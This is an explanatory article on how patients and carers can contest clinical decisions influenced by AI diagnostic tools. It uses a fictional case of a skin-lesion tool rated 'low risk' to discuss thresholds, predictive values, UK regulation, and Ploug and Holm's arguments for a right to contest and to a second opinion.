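# Reviewing and challenging clinical decisions influenced by AI diagnostic tools

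## What it means to challenge a decision that an AI tool helped to make

An AI diagnostic tool is software that uses machine learning to detect, rule out, rank or estimate the risk of a condition in a particular patient. In machine learning, developers give a statistical model many past cases with known answers, and a training procedure adjusts the model until its answers come close to the known ones, so nobody writes out the rules for recognising the disease. Many of these tools work on images, such as brain scans, mammograms and photographs of skin. The UK's National Health Service (NHS) already uses AI to spot strokes and skin cancers early, according to *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), a press release from the UK regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA).

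A tool's output is whatever it returns for one patient, such as a flag, a score, a marked image or a written suggestion. In most settings, a clinician then decides what to do about it. To contest (or challenge) that decision is to question it in a way that obliges someone to reconsider it and answer. This requires a review, meaning a fresh look by a person with the competence and authority to change the decision, rather than just a polite acknowledgement of a worried phone call.

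Joan Pritchard, an invented patient, is 74 and has a brown patch on her left calf. A nurse at her GP practice photographs the patch through a magnifying lens and uploads the picture to a tool that estimates the risk of skin cancer. The tool returns "low risk". The GP reads this, glances at the patch, and tells Joan she needs no referral. Her daughter Helen, who drives her to appointments and does her shopping, doubts the result. Helen has watched the patch grow since the spring, and it bled once in August. Nobody asked about the growth or the bleeding. Helen knows software was involved only because the nurse happened to mention it.

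### From a photograph to "low risk"

The software stores Joan's photograph as a grid of numbers recording colour and brightness. The model combines those numbers, using weights fixed during training, into a single score between 0 and 1, say 0.07. That score can be read as a 7% chance of cancer only if somebody has checked that about 7 in 100 patients with such a score turn out to have the disease.

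A score leads to a decision only once someone has picked a threshold. That is usually the manufacturer, the company legally responsible for the tool as a medical device. The tool clears Joan with the threshold at 0.10, but the same score from the same photograph would have sent her to a dermatologist if the threshold had been 0.05.

Her GP may never learn how close her score was to the cutoff. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2023) catalogued 104 AI products for interpreting medical images that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared between January 2016 and October 2023. Yes-or-no outputs were by far the most common. Some products gave a numerical score, and fewer gave a category such as low, medium or high. The counts are three years old and American, but the design choice matters anywhere, because a clinician who sees only "low risk" cannot tell whether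 the score was well below the cutoff or just under it.

Sensitivity is the share of ill people a tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. Lowering the threshold for flagging means fewer missed cancers but more false alarms. A flagged patient wants to know how likely she is to be ill, which neither figure measures. That likelihood is the positive predictive value, the share of flagged people who have the condition, and it depends heavily on how common the condition is among those tested.

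Suppose GPs use a tool with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 80% on 10,000 people, of whom 100 have skin cancer. The tool flags 95 of the 100 and clears the other 5. It also flags 1,980 of the 9,900 people without skin cancer. So 95 of the 2,075 flagged people have cancer, a positive predictive value of just under 5%. In a specialist clinic where 1,000 in 10,000 people have skin cancer, the positive predictive value would rise to about 35%, assuming the tool's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, which they may not. But an all-clear would be less reliable in the clinic, where about 1 in 145 of the people cleared would have cancer, compared with roughly 1 in 1,600 at the GP practices.

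These facts are all about groups, so Helen could accept every one of them and still be right about her mother, who might be one of the five.

### Where the tool sits in the decision

Triage tools made up 59% of the products in the American catalogue, including all 14 for bleeding inside the skull. These tools flag suspicious scans so that a clinician opens them sooner, but they do not mark where on the image the problem might be. Although a person eventually reads every scan, a patient whose scan waits at the bottom of the list is unlikely to find out why, which makes the tool's influence hard to challenge. Clinicians can also read too much into the absence of a flag. McNamara and colleagues cite an FDA letter reminding healthcare providers that triage tools for strokes caused by a blockage in a large brain vessel are not diagnostic and cannot rule out a blockage.

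Other tools give prompts while the clinician is reading the image. They may mark a suspicious area, score it, or both. The clinician can see the image and the output together and, at least in principle, disagree immediately.

A tool can also act as a second reader. In UK breast screening, two people normally read each mammogram, and software could replace one of them. This helps anyone who later wants to question the result, because there are two separate opinions and any disagreement between them can be recorded. Finally, a tool can issue the result without a clinician reading the image, a use that McNamara and colleagues found for only one application.

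Joan's case is hard to classify. On paper, her GP made the decision, with the tool as a prompt. But the GP, who is not a skin specialist, looked at the patch for a few seconds after reading the tool's "low risk" result. If this GP would never refer a patient whom the tool had cleared, then in practice the tool made the decision.

The document to check is the manufacturer's statement of intended purpose, which sets out what the tool is for, which patients it is meant for and who should use it. UK rules require manufacturers to state a device's purpose clearly, according to the regulator's *Impact of AI on the regulation of medical products* (MHRA, 2024). If the statement for Joan's tool describes an aid for dermatologists, or excludes patches that have bled, Helen has grounds to challenge the decision without having to judge how well the model works.

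### What Helen could contest, and when

Much of the thinking about contesting AI comes from outside medicine. For *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt*, Jin and Salehi (2024) interviewed 17 people in the US public defence community about software that the state uses to convict defendants, such as facial recognition. They also draw on earlier research to ask who contests, what they contest, and when, and these questions apply well to medicine. Jin and Salehi distinguish between contesting a single output, a decision that someone made using it, and the system as a whole. In medicine, it's worth adding the input data to that list.

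Helen's best argument is probably about the data. The tool had one photograph and no record of growth or bleeding, and the photograph might have been blurred or shown the wrong mark. If so, the result would be no use to Joan even if the model worked as its makers intended. The remedy is a better photograph and a proper history.

She could instead dispute the output, arguing that the model should not have rated a good picture of this patch as "low risk". Putting the same picture through the same model will normally produce the same score, so testing this claim takes an independent opinion, most obviously from a dermatologist.

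Or she could challenge the GP's decision. A low risk is still some risk, so a GP who knows about the bleeding may have good reason to refer Joan whatever the tool returned. Referring her would be an override, a clinician's decision to act against the tool's output. The GP can override the tool without first showing that it was wrong.

The last target of a challenge is the practice's choice to use the tool at all. Perhaps the manufacturer tested it on few people of Joan's age or skin tone. The healthcare provider, meaning the hospital, practice or service that uses the tool on patients, has to answer this challenge. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* (2025), an article by researchers in ethics, law and the social sciences, also counts rejecting AI outright as a form of contestation.

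These distinctions matter because a reply to one complaint can be mistaken for a reply to another. If Helen tells the practice that the computer got it wrong, the practice can truthfully answer that the tool is legally on the market and performed well in testing. That answer is about the system and does not address the decision about her mother's leg.

How a decision can be challenged also depends on who is challenging it. A clinician has the authority to override an output, often within seconds. A patient has to persuade somebody else to act. So does a carer, meaning a relative, friend or other person who looks after the patient and may speak with or for them, but a carer may first have to show that the patient wants them to speak, as Helen may have to for Joan. These groups also need different information. In the research that Jin and Salehi review, a confidence level can help both the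 people who use a system and those it affects, whereas an explanation of how the decision was made, covering the organisation as well as the technology, may chiefly help the affected person and their advocates.

A challenge is usually easiest before treatment, when it may require only another appointment. Once treatment has begun, a challenge can still stop or change it, though some of the harm may already have happened. After treatment, the original decision may be impossible to undo, leaving only redress, meaning any correction, explanation, apology or compensation a patient is due after a wrong decision.

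People whom a tool wrongly clears are in a worse position to challenge the decision than people it wrongly flags. A false alarm normally leads to further tests, which tend to expose the mistake. Joan goes home with no treatment or follow-up booked, so nothing in her ordinary care will reveal the error until the disease becomes apparent. Her chance of an early correction depends largely on her daughter's persistence.

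*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* sets out a procedure that Lyons and colleagues proposed in 2021. After the system reaches a decision, the person is notified of it, told that they can contest it, and given an explanation. They then have a way to start a challenge, which leads to a review. Joan was told of the decision, but the procedure stopped there. Even a very good explanation would not have fixed this, because she would still have had no one to take her objection to. The same article argues that the burden of proof should lie with whoever operates the system, not with the person who contests the decision. This standard is demanding, but otherwise Helen would have to prove the presence of a melanoma from home.

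### The UK principle of "contestability and redress"

Contestability is the last of five principles in the UK government's white paper on a "pro-innovation" approach to AI, which asked existing regulators to apply the principles within their own remits. The MHRA published its account of how it was doing so on 30 April 2024. In the MHRA's summary, the principle covers users, "impacted third parties" and others involved in the AI life cycle. "Where appropriate", they should have a way to challenge what an AI system decides or brings about, if it does harm or "creates material risk of harm".

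Joan seems to fit this wording, as a third party to a tool that her GP uses. Helen's position is less clear. The condition about harm is harder for both of them to meet. Whether the "low risk" result puts Joan in danger depends on whether the patch is cancerous, which is what they want somebody to find out. Under a strict reading of the principle, they would have to establish at the start what only a review could tell them. Under a more generous reading, a changing, bleeding patch would be risk enough. The summary does not settle which reading applies. It also refers to an "AI decision", although the decision Helen objects to is, at least formally, the GP's.

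The MHRA wrote that the current device regulations "map well" to the five principles, but the mapping is weak for this one, which the paper explicitly applies in only one sentence, about the ability to monitor changes to AI products. The context is predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer sets out in advance how it will alter a model and check the effects. Such records could help in a dispute. If Joan's case came up again in two years, a reviewer would want to know which version of the model had scored her photograph and what had changed since. But the records are useful only once a review is under way.

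Anyone can use the Yellow Card scheme to report a concern about a medicine or device to the MHRA, including a device that contains AI. Many clinicians don't know that the scheme covers these devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*. A Yellow Card report is about the product, so it does not oblige Joan's GP to look at her leg again.

The MHRA does not deserve all the blame for this. It regulates products, it had about three full-time staff working on AI devices at the time, and it does not supervise GPs' referrals. The white paper's method is more to blame. When each regulator applies a principle only within its own remit, it may leave nobody clearly responsible for hearing a challenge to a clinical decision that was influenced by a product.

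In September 2026 the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare (2026), an independent body that the MHRA had set up a year earlier, published its recommendations. They include an expectation that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care, so Helen would not have had to rely on a nurse mentioning it. HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* reports that the Commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring health organisations together so that patients have access to redress when care falls below a reasonable standard. Redress would help Joan if the patch turned out to be cancer and her care had been poor, but Helen is asking for a second look before anyone knows whether it is cancer.

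The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). The law firm Burges Salmon notes in *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026) that this does not immediately change the law.

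## The case for a patient's right to contest, and the information it requires

*The four dimensions of contestable AI diagnostics* (Ploug and Holm, 2020) explains in detail why a patient should have a right to challenge a decision like Joan's, and what the patient would need to know to use that right. Thomas Ploug is a Danish philosopher, and Søren Holm is a Danish doctor and philosopher who works in Manchester and Oslo.

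### From explanation to contestation

Ploug and Holm started from a review of 84 sets of ethical guidelines for AI, which had found wide agreement that AI decisions should be transparent or explainable, but much less agreement about what that meant. Some guideline writers had the source code in mind, others the use of data or the degree of automation. The most demanding interpretation would require an explanation of why a diagnosis was the best scientific account of the patient's signs and symptoms, while the least demanding would require only a statement that a machine had reached the diagnosis from health data. Joan's GP could give that statement in one sentence, but it would not help Helen.

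Ploug and Holm judge an explanation by what the patient wants it for, and consider it good enough if the patient could use it to challenge the decision. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to contest certain automated decisions, and they interpret its vague requirement for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in light of that right. They call the right empty unless it comes with the information a person needs to use it, a combination they call effective contestability. If Helen can tell the practice only that she disagrees, the practice can record her disagreement and do nothing.

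In Joan's case, Helen doesn't need an explanation of the model's weights to object that the tool had no record of the bleeding. This counts against the claim by some lawyers, quoted in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, that nobody can contest a decision without knowing how the algorithm works.

### Four dimensions and thirteen items

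Ploug and Holm identify four aspects of an AI-assisted diagnosis that a patient may want to contest, and tie each to an interest she already has. One is the use of her personal data. Health records can be sensitive, old, one-sided or wrong, so their use can affect both her privacy and her health. To contest this use, she needs to know what types of data the tool used and where they came from.

Bias threatens a patient's interest in not being discriminated against. It can come from a model's training cases or from the people who labelled them. Ploug and Holm cite a widely used health care prediction algorithm, where correcting a racial bias would have raised the percentage of black patients receiving extra care from 17.7% to 46.5%. A patient can rarely spot bias from her own result, so she needs to know what data the developers used for training, who labelled it, and what tests for bias have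 been run. If the answers give her reason to suspect bias, she should also be able to demand an investigation of her own case, which could involve changing a detail of the input to see whether the output changes.

Patients have an interest in avoiding harm from misdiagnosis, and even a good tool will misdiagnose some people. To contest a tool's diagnostic performance, a patient needs its accuracy figures and an account of the tests behind them. Yet Ploug and Holm concede that contesting a diagnosis merely because the tool might perform poorly "makes little sense", since such a challenge does not identify what somebody should have considered instead. They therefore add that the patient needs to know the key indicators for the individual diagnosis, the alternatives to it, and the changes that would lead to a new decision.

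How work is divided between the tool and professionals can also cause harm. Some arrangements encourage automation bias, in which professionals accept the tool's output without enough checking or overlook what it missed. The patient therefore needs to know what the tool and the professionals each did, and who is responsible.

That makes thirteen items. The entries for Joan are fictional and describe no real product.

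| Dimension | What the patient needs to know | Joan's case |
|---|---|---|
| Data | 1. Types of personal data | One photograph of the patch |
| Data | 2. Sources of the data | The practice nurse, who took the photograph at the appointment |
| Bias | 3. Training data | 60,000 photographs from hospital skin clinics, few of them of people over 70 |
| Bias | 4. Who labelled the training data | Dermatologists, with laboratory results where surgeons had removed the patch |
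| Bias | 5. Tests for bias | The manufacturer compared results by age and sex, but not by skin tone |
| Performance | 6. Level of performance | Sensitivity 95%, specificity 80% |
| Performance | 7. Tests behind those figures | 4,000 photographs from hospital clinics, none from a GP practice |
| Performance | 8. Key inputs behind the result | The photograph alone, with no record of growth or bleeding |
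| Performance | 9. Alternatives and their probabilities | Skin cancer, with a score of 0.07 (a 7% chance, if somebody has checked the scores against real outcomes) |
| Performance | 10. What would lead to a fresh decision | Growth, bleeding or a change of colour |
| Division of labour | 11. The tool's part | It assessed the photograph before the GP looked at the patch |
| Division of labour | 12. The professionals' part | The nurse took the photograph; the GP read the result, glanced at the patch and decided against a referral |
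| Division of labour | 13. Who is responsible | The GP for the decision, the practice for using the tool, the manufacturer for the tool itself |

Item 10 could have changed the appointment, because if the GP had mentioned that growth or bleeding would be a reason to think again, Helen could have replied then that the patch had grown and bled. Item 8 leads her to the same objection. Items 3 and 7 support a weaker complaint, that the manufacturer trained and tested the tool on hospital patients, who may differ from those at a GP practice. This is a reason to doubt the tool's result, but it doesn't show that the tool was wrong about Joan.

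The list doesn't name anyone who will look at the decision again. Ploug and Holm describe effective contestation as working "through a demand for an adequate explanation", which would still leave Helen with no one to whom she could report the flaw in item 8. In *AI in medicine*, a set of lecture slides, Holm accepts that a patient sometimes needs an adequate response to her challenge rather than an explanation. The view in the slides is better, and it means that a right to contest must include more than the thirteen items.

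### What the patient should hear without asking

Ploug and Holm expect most patients to be content with their doctor's ordinary explanation. They therefore propose only one duty that applies every time a clinician uses advice from an AI tool, which is to tell the patient that they used it. The National Commission makes a similar recommendation, that patients should know when AI plays a part in their care.

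The remaining information is due only if the patient contests the advice. But the developer and the healthcare provider must be able to produce all thirteen items at that point, and the provider must already have trained its staff to pass them on and to help the patient judge whether her challenge has a basis. In practice, Joan's GP surgery could not wait until its first complaint to ask the manufacturer how it had tested the tool.

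Holm and Ploug (2024), in *Co-Reasoning and Epistemic Inequality in AI Supported Medical Decision-Making*, argue that patients should receive the rest of the information only when they ask for it. They point out that explainability and contestability are "abilities", which a patient may use or ignore. They make an exception where an unrequested explanation would do some good, such as helping a patient change her behaviour and avoid a recurrence.

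The one standing duty still seems inadequate. Joan would learn that software was involved, but not that she may question the result or whom to ask. Most patients who do not know they can request an explanation will not request one. The procedure Lyons and colleagues proposed is better here because it includes telling people that they can contest the decision. The duty's wording is also awkward for triage. If a tool leaves a scan at the bottom of the list, it is unclear whether the clinician who eventually reads it has "used" the tool's advice.

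### Does this hold AI to a higher standard than doctors?

One objection to requiring AI diagnostic tools to explain their outputs is that doctors' reasoning is often opaque too, so it is unfair to demand more of software. *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a systematic review of the debate over AI decision support, traces this double-standards objection to London, who raised it in 2019. London called the opacity of machine learning "not radically different from routine aspects of medical decision-making", in a passage quoted by *Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence*. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* gives the example of intensive care, where intuition or implicit bias often enters into a doctor's decision to admit a patient.

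Of the 44 publications in the systematic review, 27 held that AI can be ethically acceptable in health care without being explainable, though some of these said it depends on the context. The other 17 held that AI must be explainable. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* takes one of the stricter positions. It draws on the American Medical Association's code of ethics to argue that doctors must be able to explain the care they give if it is to respect a patient's dignity and autonomy, so they should avoid the straightforward use of black-box AI.

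Ploug and Holm accept that doctors can be biased and mistaken, and that they are arguably black boxes as well. They conclude that patients should be able to contest doctors' diagnoses too, using a different list, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's "training data". Ploug and Holm (2021), in *Right to Contest AI Diagnostics*, build this into the definition: the right to contest AI decisions must be an application of a more general right to contest medical decisions. (They also expand the thirteen items to fourteen, and require that the right be proportional to its costs for other people.)

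This is a good answer to the charge of unfairness. The objector has shown that doctors and AI tools should be treated similarly, which doesn't justify exempting both from the information requirements. However, Ploug and Holm (2020) left it to others to list the information doctors should have to provide. Until that list exists, more will be required of AI tools in practice.

Their later work makes the reply harder to defend. Ploug and Holm (2023), in *The right to a second opinion on Artificial Intelligence diagnosis*, call AI a "special case" that justifies a right limited to AI. One of their reasons contradicts their 2020 claim that nobody could fully replicate a doctor's reasoning. They now write that a doctor can make all the premises of a diagnosis explicit, and that the reasoning "can be fully replicated stepwise". The earlier claim is more believable. Even their own example of a doctor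 giving a reason, "I have seen many patients with symptoms like yours", appeals to experience that no patient could retrace.

Ploug and Holm have a better reason for treating AI differently. Explaining a diagnosis is partly a moral act, because the doctor must judge what this patient can follow, what she wants to know and where she is vulnerable. They expect AI tools to outperform doctors at diagnosis in some fields long before the tools can make those judgments. This argument is easy to accept for a program that returns only "low risk", but it is weaker for conversational systems, which can at least adjust an explanation to the person asking.

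### Accuracy, and whether patients can use the information

Another worry is that explainable tools will perform worse. Under one strict definition, simulatability, a person must be able to work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. Nobody can do that with a deep learning model, so a regulator who insisted on it would rule out some of the most accurate systems. Ploug and Holm answer that contestability requires only facts about how the developers built and tested the model, plus the key indicators behind the result. Collecting these facts and training staff costs money but doesn't require changing the model.

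For eleven of the thirteen items this seems right, because the answers lie in documents or with the people involved. Items 8 and 9 are harder. If the key input is a photograph, Helen still cannot tell which feature of it mattered without an explanation technique that can reliably show her, if one exists. Item 9 requires the probabilities of the alternatives, which a tool with a yes-or-no output does not report. A manufacturer could probably add them without making the tool less accurate, but it would have to change the product.

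Another doubt is whether patients could use such facts. Holm and Ploug address this by comparing medicine to car repair. Qualifying as a mechanic in Denmark takes four and a half years, and a car owner is not wronged when she gets a very simplified explanation of why her car won't go into reverse. She would have a grievance if the mechanic refused to explain when asked, brushed off a polite challenge, or dismissed her description of how the car behaves. Likewise, it is not wrong in itself that a doctor knows more than a patient, and the patient is not obliged to reason through the case with the doctor.

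Holm and Ploug reject Salloch and Eriksen's suggestion that a rudimentary explanation of an AI result succeeds if it establishes trust. A doctor who aimed at trust would mention a tool's reassuring features and suppress the others, which would be deceptive. On their view, a GP who knew that the manufacturer had tested Joan's tool only in hospitals should not withhold this to avoid worrying her.

The analogy partly fits Joan's case. Her account of the growth and the bleeding is like a driver's description of how the car behaves, and nobody asked for it. But the analogy makes medical errors seem easier to notice than they are. A driver finds out the same afternoon that the gearbox is still broken, while Joan may not learn of a missed cancer for months.

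Patients can use some of the information without help, as Helen could with items 1, 2, 8, 10 and 12. In the studies covered by *Patient Concerns Regarding Artificial Intelligence Applications in Health Care*, patients wanted to make this sort of challenge, objecting when an AI decision rested on flawed data or assumptions. Most people would need somebody to interpret items 3 to 7. Ploug and Holm assign that job to trained staff, but give no evidence that the training would work or that a small practice could provide it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* sets the right test, which is whether a safeguard works under the conditions in which it has to protect the patient. Patients' difficulty in using some of the information does not defeat the right to contest, but it shows that giving them the facts will often not be enough.

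### A second opinion

In 2023, Ploug and Holm argued for a right to a second opinion on the grounds that people have a right to protect themselves effectively against harm. They hold that AI will inevitably cause some harm, because training data and information about a given patient are never perfect, and that banning imperfect tools would deny people those that already match the average doctor. They claim that a second opinion protects patients better than the alternatives and that no compelling reason counts against it. The right they propose is a positive one, meaning that the health service has to arrange the second opinion rather than merely allow it.

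One of their reasons for limiting the right to AI is that doctors who work with a tool may defer to it and gradually lose the skills to do without it, so the doctor who signs off a result may be a weak check. Another is that a "locked" model, one that does not change in use, makes systematic errors. It will return the same wrong answer whenever it gets the same input, whereas a doctor can reconsider. Language models are less predictable, but asking them again is no safer. *A Relational Framework for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Shared Decision Making* describes a test of ten language models on written cases. When asked "Are you sure?" and given no new clinical information, the models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than the reverse, so their overall diagnostic accuracy fell.

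These reasons justify a second opinion when an AI tool has shaped the diagnosis, but they do not rule one out for patients whose doctors did not use a tool. Ploug and Holm acknowledge that widespread loss of skill could strengthen the case for a general right to a second opinion.

They would also accept an opinion from a second, wholly independent AI system, which might be cheaper than a doctor and in time more accurate. For now, they would let patients choose between a doctor and a second system, and they leave open what makes one system independent of another. Joan's case suggests that an independent model is not enough. A rival company's software could score the same photograph, again with no record of growth or bleeding, and return "low risk" for the same reason, so Helen needs an opinion from somebody who asks about the bleeding.

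The right to a second opinion also supports a bolder proposal. Ploug and Holm argue that if a tool clearly outperforms doctors, patients should have a right to be offered its diagnosis even when no doctor can reconstruct its reasoning. The second opinion would then give some of the protection that an explanation normally provides. *Medical artificial intelligence and the right to health* argues for a related right to medical AI as a class of care, though not to any particular product. Both arguments depend on evidence that the tool does better for patients like the one being treated, and Joan's tool in the table lacks that evidence.

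### Refusing AI altogether

Ploug and Holm had already defended a right to withdraw from AI diagnosis and treatment planning. They based it on the doctor's role in helping patients form and act on their own preferences, the bias and opacity of AI systems, and rational concern about what AI will do to society. The third ground is unusual in medical ethics because it treats the patient as a citizen who may refuse AI as a political act. Her concerns must be rational and meet the standards of public reason, which roughly means that she can defend them to people who do not share her outlook.

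A reply published in the same journal in 2020 accepted the right but rejected the appeal to rational interests, because somebody would then have to judge each patient's ideology or religion. It based the right on individual autonomy and social pluralism instead. Under its version, a patient could not use the right to make a doctor cause unnecessary harm or provide futile treatment, to impose excessive costs, or to deprive other patients of adequate care. The reply's argument is stronger, because a GP with ten minutes per patient is not able to judge a patient's ideology.

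In the UK, patients can refuse treatment for any reason. It is less clear whether they can refuse to have AI analyse their samples, because professionals normally decide how to process them, according to *Ethical and legal considerations influencing human involvement*. It may be equally unclear whether Joan could refuse AI analysis of a photograph of her leg. Some patients see no problem with doctors using AI without asking them. "You don't ask the patient whether the doctor is allowed to use computers," one participant said in *Expectations and attitudes towards medical artificial intelligence*, an interview study about stroke care.

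A right to refuse AI-assisted care is of little practical use if the hospital has no alternative to offer. *Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care*, which deals with language models, finds the claim to refuse strongest where AI threatens privacy, human oversight or equitable care, and weaker where a hospital would have to run parallel staff and systems.

By 2023, Ploug and Holm themselves regarded refusal as the less effective protection. It lets a patient avoid an error without correcting it, and she loses whatever benefit the tool would have brought. As the tools improve, fewer people will want to give up that benefit. If Joan had refused, she would have had only the GP's glance at the patch.

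### Why risk categories are not enough

The EU's AI Act sorts AI systems by risk and puts strict controls on the makers and users of high-risk ones, including medical AI. In a 2025 commentary, Ploug, Holm and three co-authors argued that this leaves out individual preferences, the long-term effects of bringing AI into health care, and patients' own part in regulation. *AI in healthcare needs patient-centred regulation to avoid discrimination* (2025), the press release for the commentary, lists the rights they want. Patients could ask for an explanation or a second opinion, and could consent to AI diagnosis or treatment planning and later change their minds. They could also object to the use of publicly available data to diagnose or screen them without their consent.

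The threshold best illustrates the point about preferences. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, observes that some patients would rather risk an unnecessary procedure than a missed disease, while others prefer the reverse. The manufacturer of Joan's tool set the threshold at 0.10 for everyone. Joan might accept a needless biopsy to be sure about a bleeding patch, but a regulator assessing the tool for the whole population cannot take that into account.

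Ploug and Holm made a wider case for the right to contest in 2023. They argued that regulators can lower the average risk, but only somebody present in a particular consultation can deal with the risk that remains. Regulators also cannot predict how much doctors will rely on a tool once it is used alongside other tools. If regulators relax a performance standard to keep costs down, it is hard to foresee which patients will suffer. They also decide for patients what risk is acceptable, which Ploug and Holm consider paternalistic.

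All of this supports giving patients rights, but rights are most helpful to those who are able to use them. Joan has a daughter who noticed the bleeding and is willing to argue. A patient who lives alone and trusts her GP may never ask a question, so she depends on the regulator to have kept bad tools off the market. Similarly, Ploug and Holm accept that risk-based regulation is necessary because it relieves individuals of some of the burden of protecting themselves.

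## What manufacturers must disclose about a tool's benefits and limits

A good tool can be unsuitable for a particular patient, and anyone trying to show this needs facts about the product. The most useful fact for Helen would still be an exclusion for patches that have bled, because the manufacturer would then be making no claim about a patch like Joan's.

Accuracy figures would help her less, and an average can hide poor results for one group. For example, the manufacturer might test the tool on 1,000 people with skin cancer, 900 of them under 70 and 100 aged 70 or over. If the tool flagged 855 of the younger people and 45 of the older ones, its overall sensitivity would be 90%, but it would have missed more than half the cancers in people of Joan's age. Helen could find this out only if the manufacturer published results by age.

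Besides the threshold, Helen would want a list of the tool's known failures so that she could check the photograph for possible causes, such as hair lying across the patch. The software version also matters because test results apply to the version the manufacturer tested. If the practice installed an update in June, the published sensitivity may be for a different version from the one that assessed Joan's picture.

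### Why the same flag deserves more doubt in one clinic than in another

How likely a flagged patient is to be ill depends on how common the condition is among the people tested, and the manufacturer cannot supply that figure for a particular clinic. For example, two clinics might each test 1,000 people using a tool with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 90%. In the first clinic, 2% of those tested are ill, as might happen in screening. In the second, 20% are ill because other doctors have already picked out the worrying cases.

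| | 2% are ill | 20% are ill |
|---|---|---|
| Ill people | 20 | 200 |
| Ill people flagged | 18 | 180 |
| Healthy people flagged | 98 | 80 |
| Share of flagged people who are ill | 18 of 116 (16%) | 180 of 260 (69%) |
| Ill people cleared | 2 | 20 |
| Healthy people cleared | 882 | 720 |
| Share of cleared people who are ill | 2 of 884 (1 in 442) | 20 of 740 (1 in 37) |

A flagged patient who doubts the result will usually be right in the first clinic, where about five in six flagged people are healthy, and usually wrong in the second. A patient whom the tool clears has more reason to doubt the result in the second clinic, because an all-clear there is about twelve times as likely to be wrong, even though the software and its published accuracy are the same in both clinics.

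A quicker way to do this calculation with other numbers is to start with the odds that a patient is ill before the test, which are 1 to 49 if 2% of patients are ill and 1 to 4 if 20% are. A flag multiplies these odds by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate, here 0.9 ÷ 0.1 = 9. The odds become 9 to 49 (a 16% chance of illness) in the first case and 9 to 4 (69%) in the second. An all-clear multiplies the starting odds by the share of ill people missed divided by the specificity, here 0.1 ÷ 0.9, or one ninth.

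The shortcut also shows why Joan's history matters so much. If a GP would put the chance of cancer at 2% for an unremarkable brown patch and 20% for one that has grown and bled, an all-clear from this tool lowers the chance to 1 in 442 for the first patch and 1 in 37 for the second. Most people would want a dermatologist to look at the second. The calculation assumes that the tool is as accurate for patches that have bled as for other patches, which needs to be checked. Sensitivity and specificity can also differ between clinics, for example because hospital patients tend to have more advanced and more obvious disease.

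So a manufacturer that wants to be understood has to publish sensitivity, specificity and the make-up of the test group. A positive predictive value alone can be badly misleading. If half the people in the manufacturer's test were ill, this tool would have a positive predictive value of 90%. A GP who read that figure in a brochure would expect nine in ten flags to be right, but in the first clinic only about one in six are.

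### Intended purpose in practice

The MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop* explains that, in UK law, a tool's intended purpose also covers the clinical context and how its outputs should influence a decision. The document reports on a February 2026 meeting of regulators, clinicians, companies and patient representatives. It is not MHRA policy, and participants discussed only products built on large language models, but the problems it describes apply more widely.

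A manufacturer's labelling, instructions for use and promotional material show how it intends its tool to be used. Someone in Helen's position may not be able to get the instructions, but she can probably find the advertising. A company that advertises its tool to GPs will struggle to argue that it built the tool for dermatologists.

The wording of a product's stated purpose determines whether the product counts as a medical device and, if so, its risk class, which affects how much scrutiny it receives. Manufacturers of low-risk devices declare for themselves that they meet the rules. For medium-risk and high-risk devices, an independent Approved Body examines the clinical evidence, labelling and instructions, according to *Information on how AI is used in Health* (2025), a background paper for a UK call for evidence. A modest statement of purpose can therefore mean that nobody outside the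 company checks what it tells users.

One of the workshop's two case studies shows how hard it can be to distinguish documentation from diagnostic support. TORTUS makes software that transcribes consultations and turns them into clinical notes, and it has declared the product a Class I device, the lowest class. Participants tried to work out when such a product starts supporting a diagnosis, which would probably move it into a higher class. The other company, Numan, positions its health coach as a wellness product outside device regulation. It was considering whether the coach could explain a customer's blood results without becoming a medical device.

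The participants thought that what a product actually does should count for more in settling these questions than a disclaimer such as "not a substitute for a doctor's advice". They were surely right, and the same applies to diagnostic tools. A manufacturer could write that its skin tool merely "supports clinical judgement" while knowing that many GPs will refer only the patients it flags. The participants were less convincing when they said that "You may have this disease", unlike "You have this disease", is not medical advice. Either statement would give a frightened patient a reason to see a doctor, just as "low risk" would give a reassured patient a reason not to.

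Clinicians may also use a tool on patients outside its intended purpose. The workshop report recommends technical barriers, since a warning in the instructions protects only those who read it. A skin tool could require the user to enter whether the patch has bled, and give no score if it has. Participants noted that lay users may not recognise when a product is working outside its tested range, and suggested that clinicians and the health system act as "smoke detectors" for such cases. In Joan's case this role would have fallen to the GP, who may not have read the instructions either.

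A narrow intended purpose helps patients like Helen against the practice, but it also gives the manufacturer a defence. The manufacturer can answer that it never recommended the tool for such a patch and that the practice made the mistake.

### Instructions for use in the UK and the EU

The UK Medical Devices Regulations 2002 take their labelling requirements from a 1993 EU directive. Manufacturers must supply the information users need to operate a device safely and properly, taking account of the users' training and knowledge. They must also state the device's intended purpose if it is not obvious. These rules long predate modern machine learning and do not specifically require manufacturers to describe training data or report results by subgroup.

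In *Chapter 10* (2022), its response to a consultation on software as a medical device, the government considered legal requirements specific to AI but decided against them because they risked being "overly prescriptive". It planned instead to add requirements for all medical software that closely follow the EU's, and to address bias and interpretability through guidance. Guidance is easier to update than regulation, but a patient has a weaker complaint against a manufacturer that ignored guidance than against one that broke a legal requirement.

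The same response left two other gaps that matter for a challenge. The first is that the government chose, for the time being, not to legally require software to keep a record of its outputs. Of those who answered the consultation's question about this, 37% favoured a requirement, 21% opposed it and 42% were unsure or had no opinion. If Joan's practice keeps only the words "low risk", her score and the version of the model may be unrecoverable.

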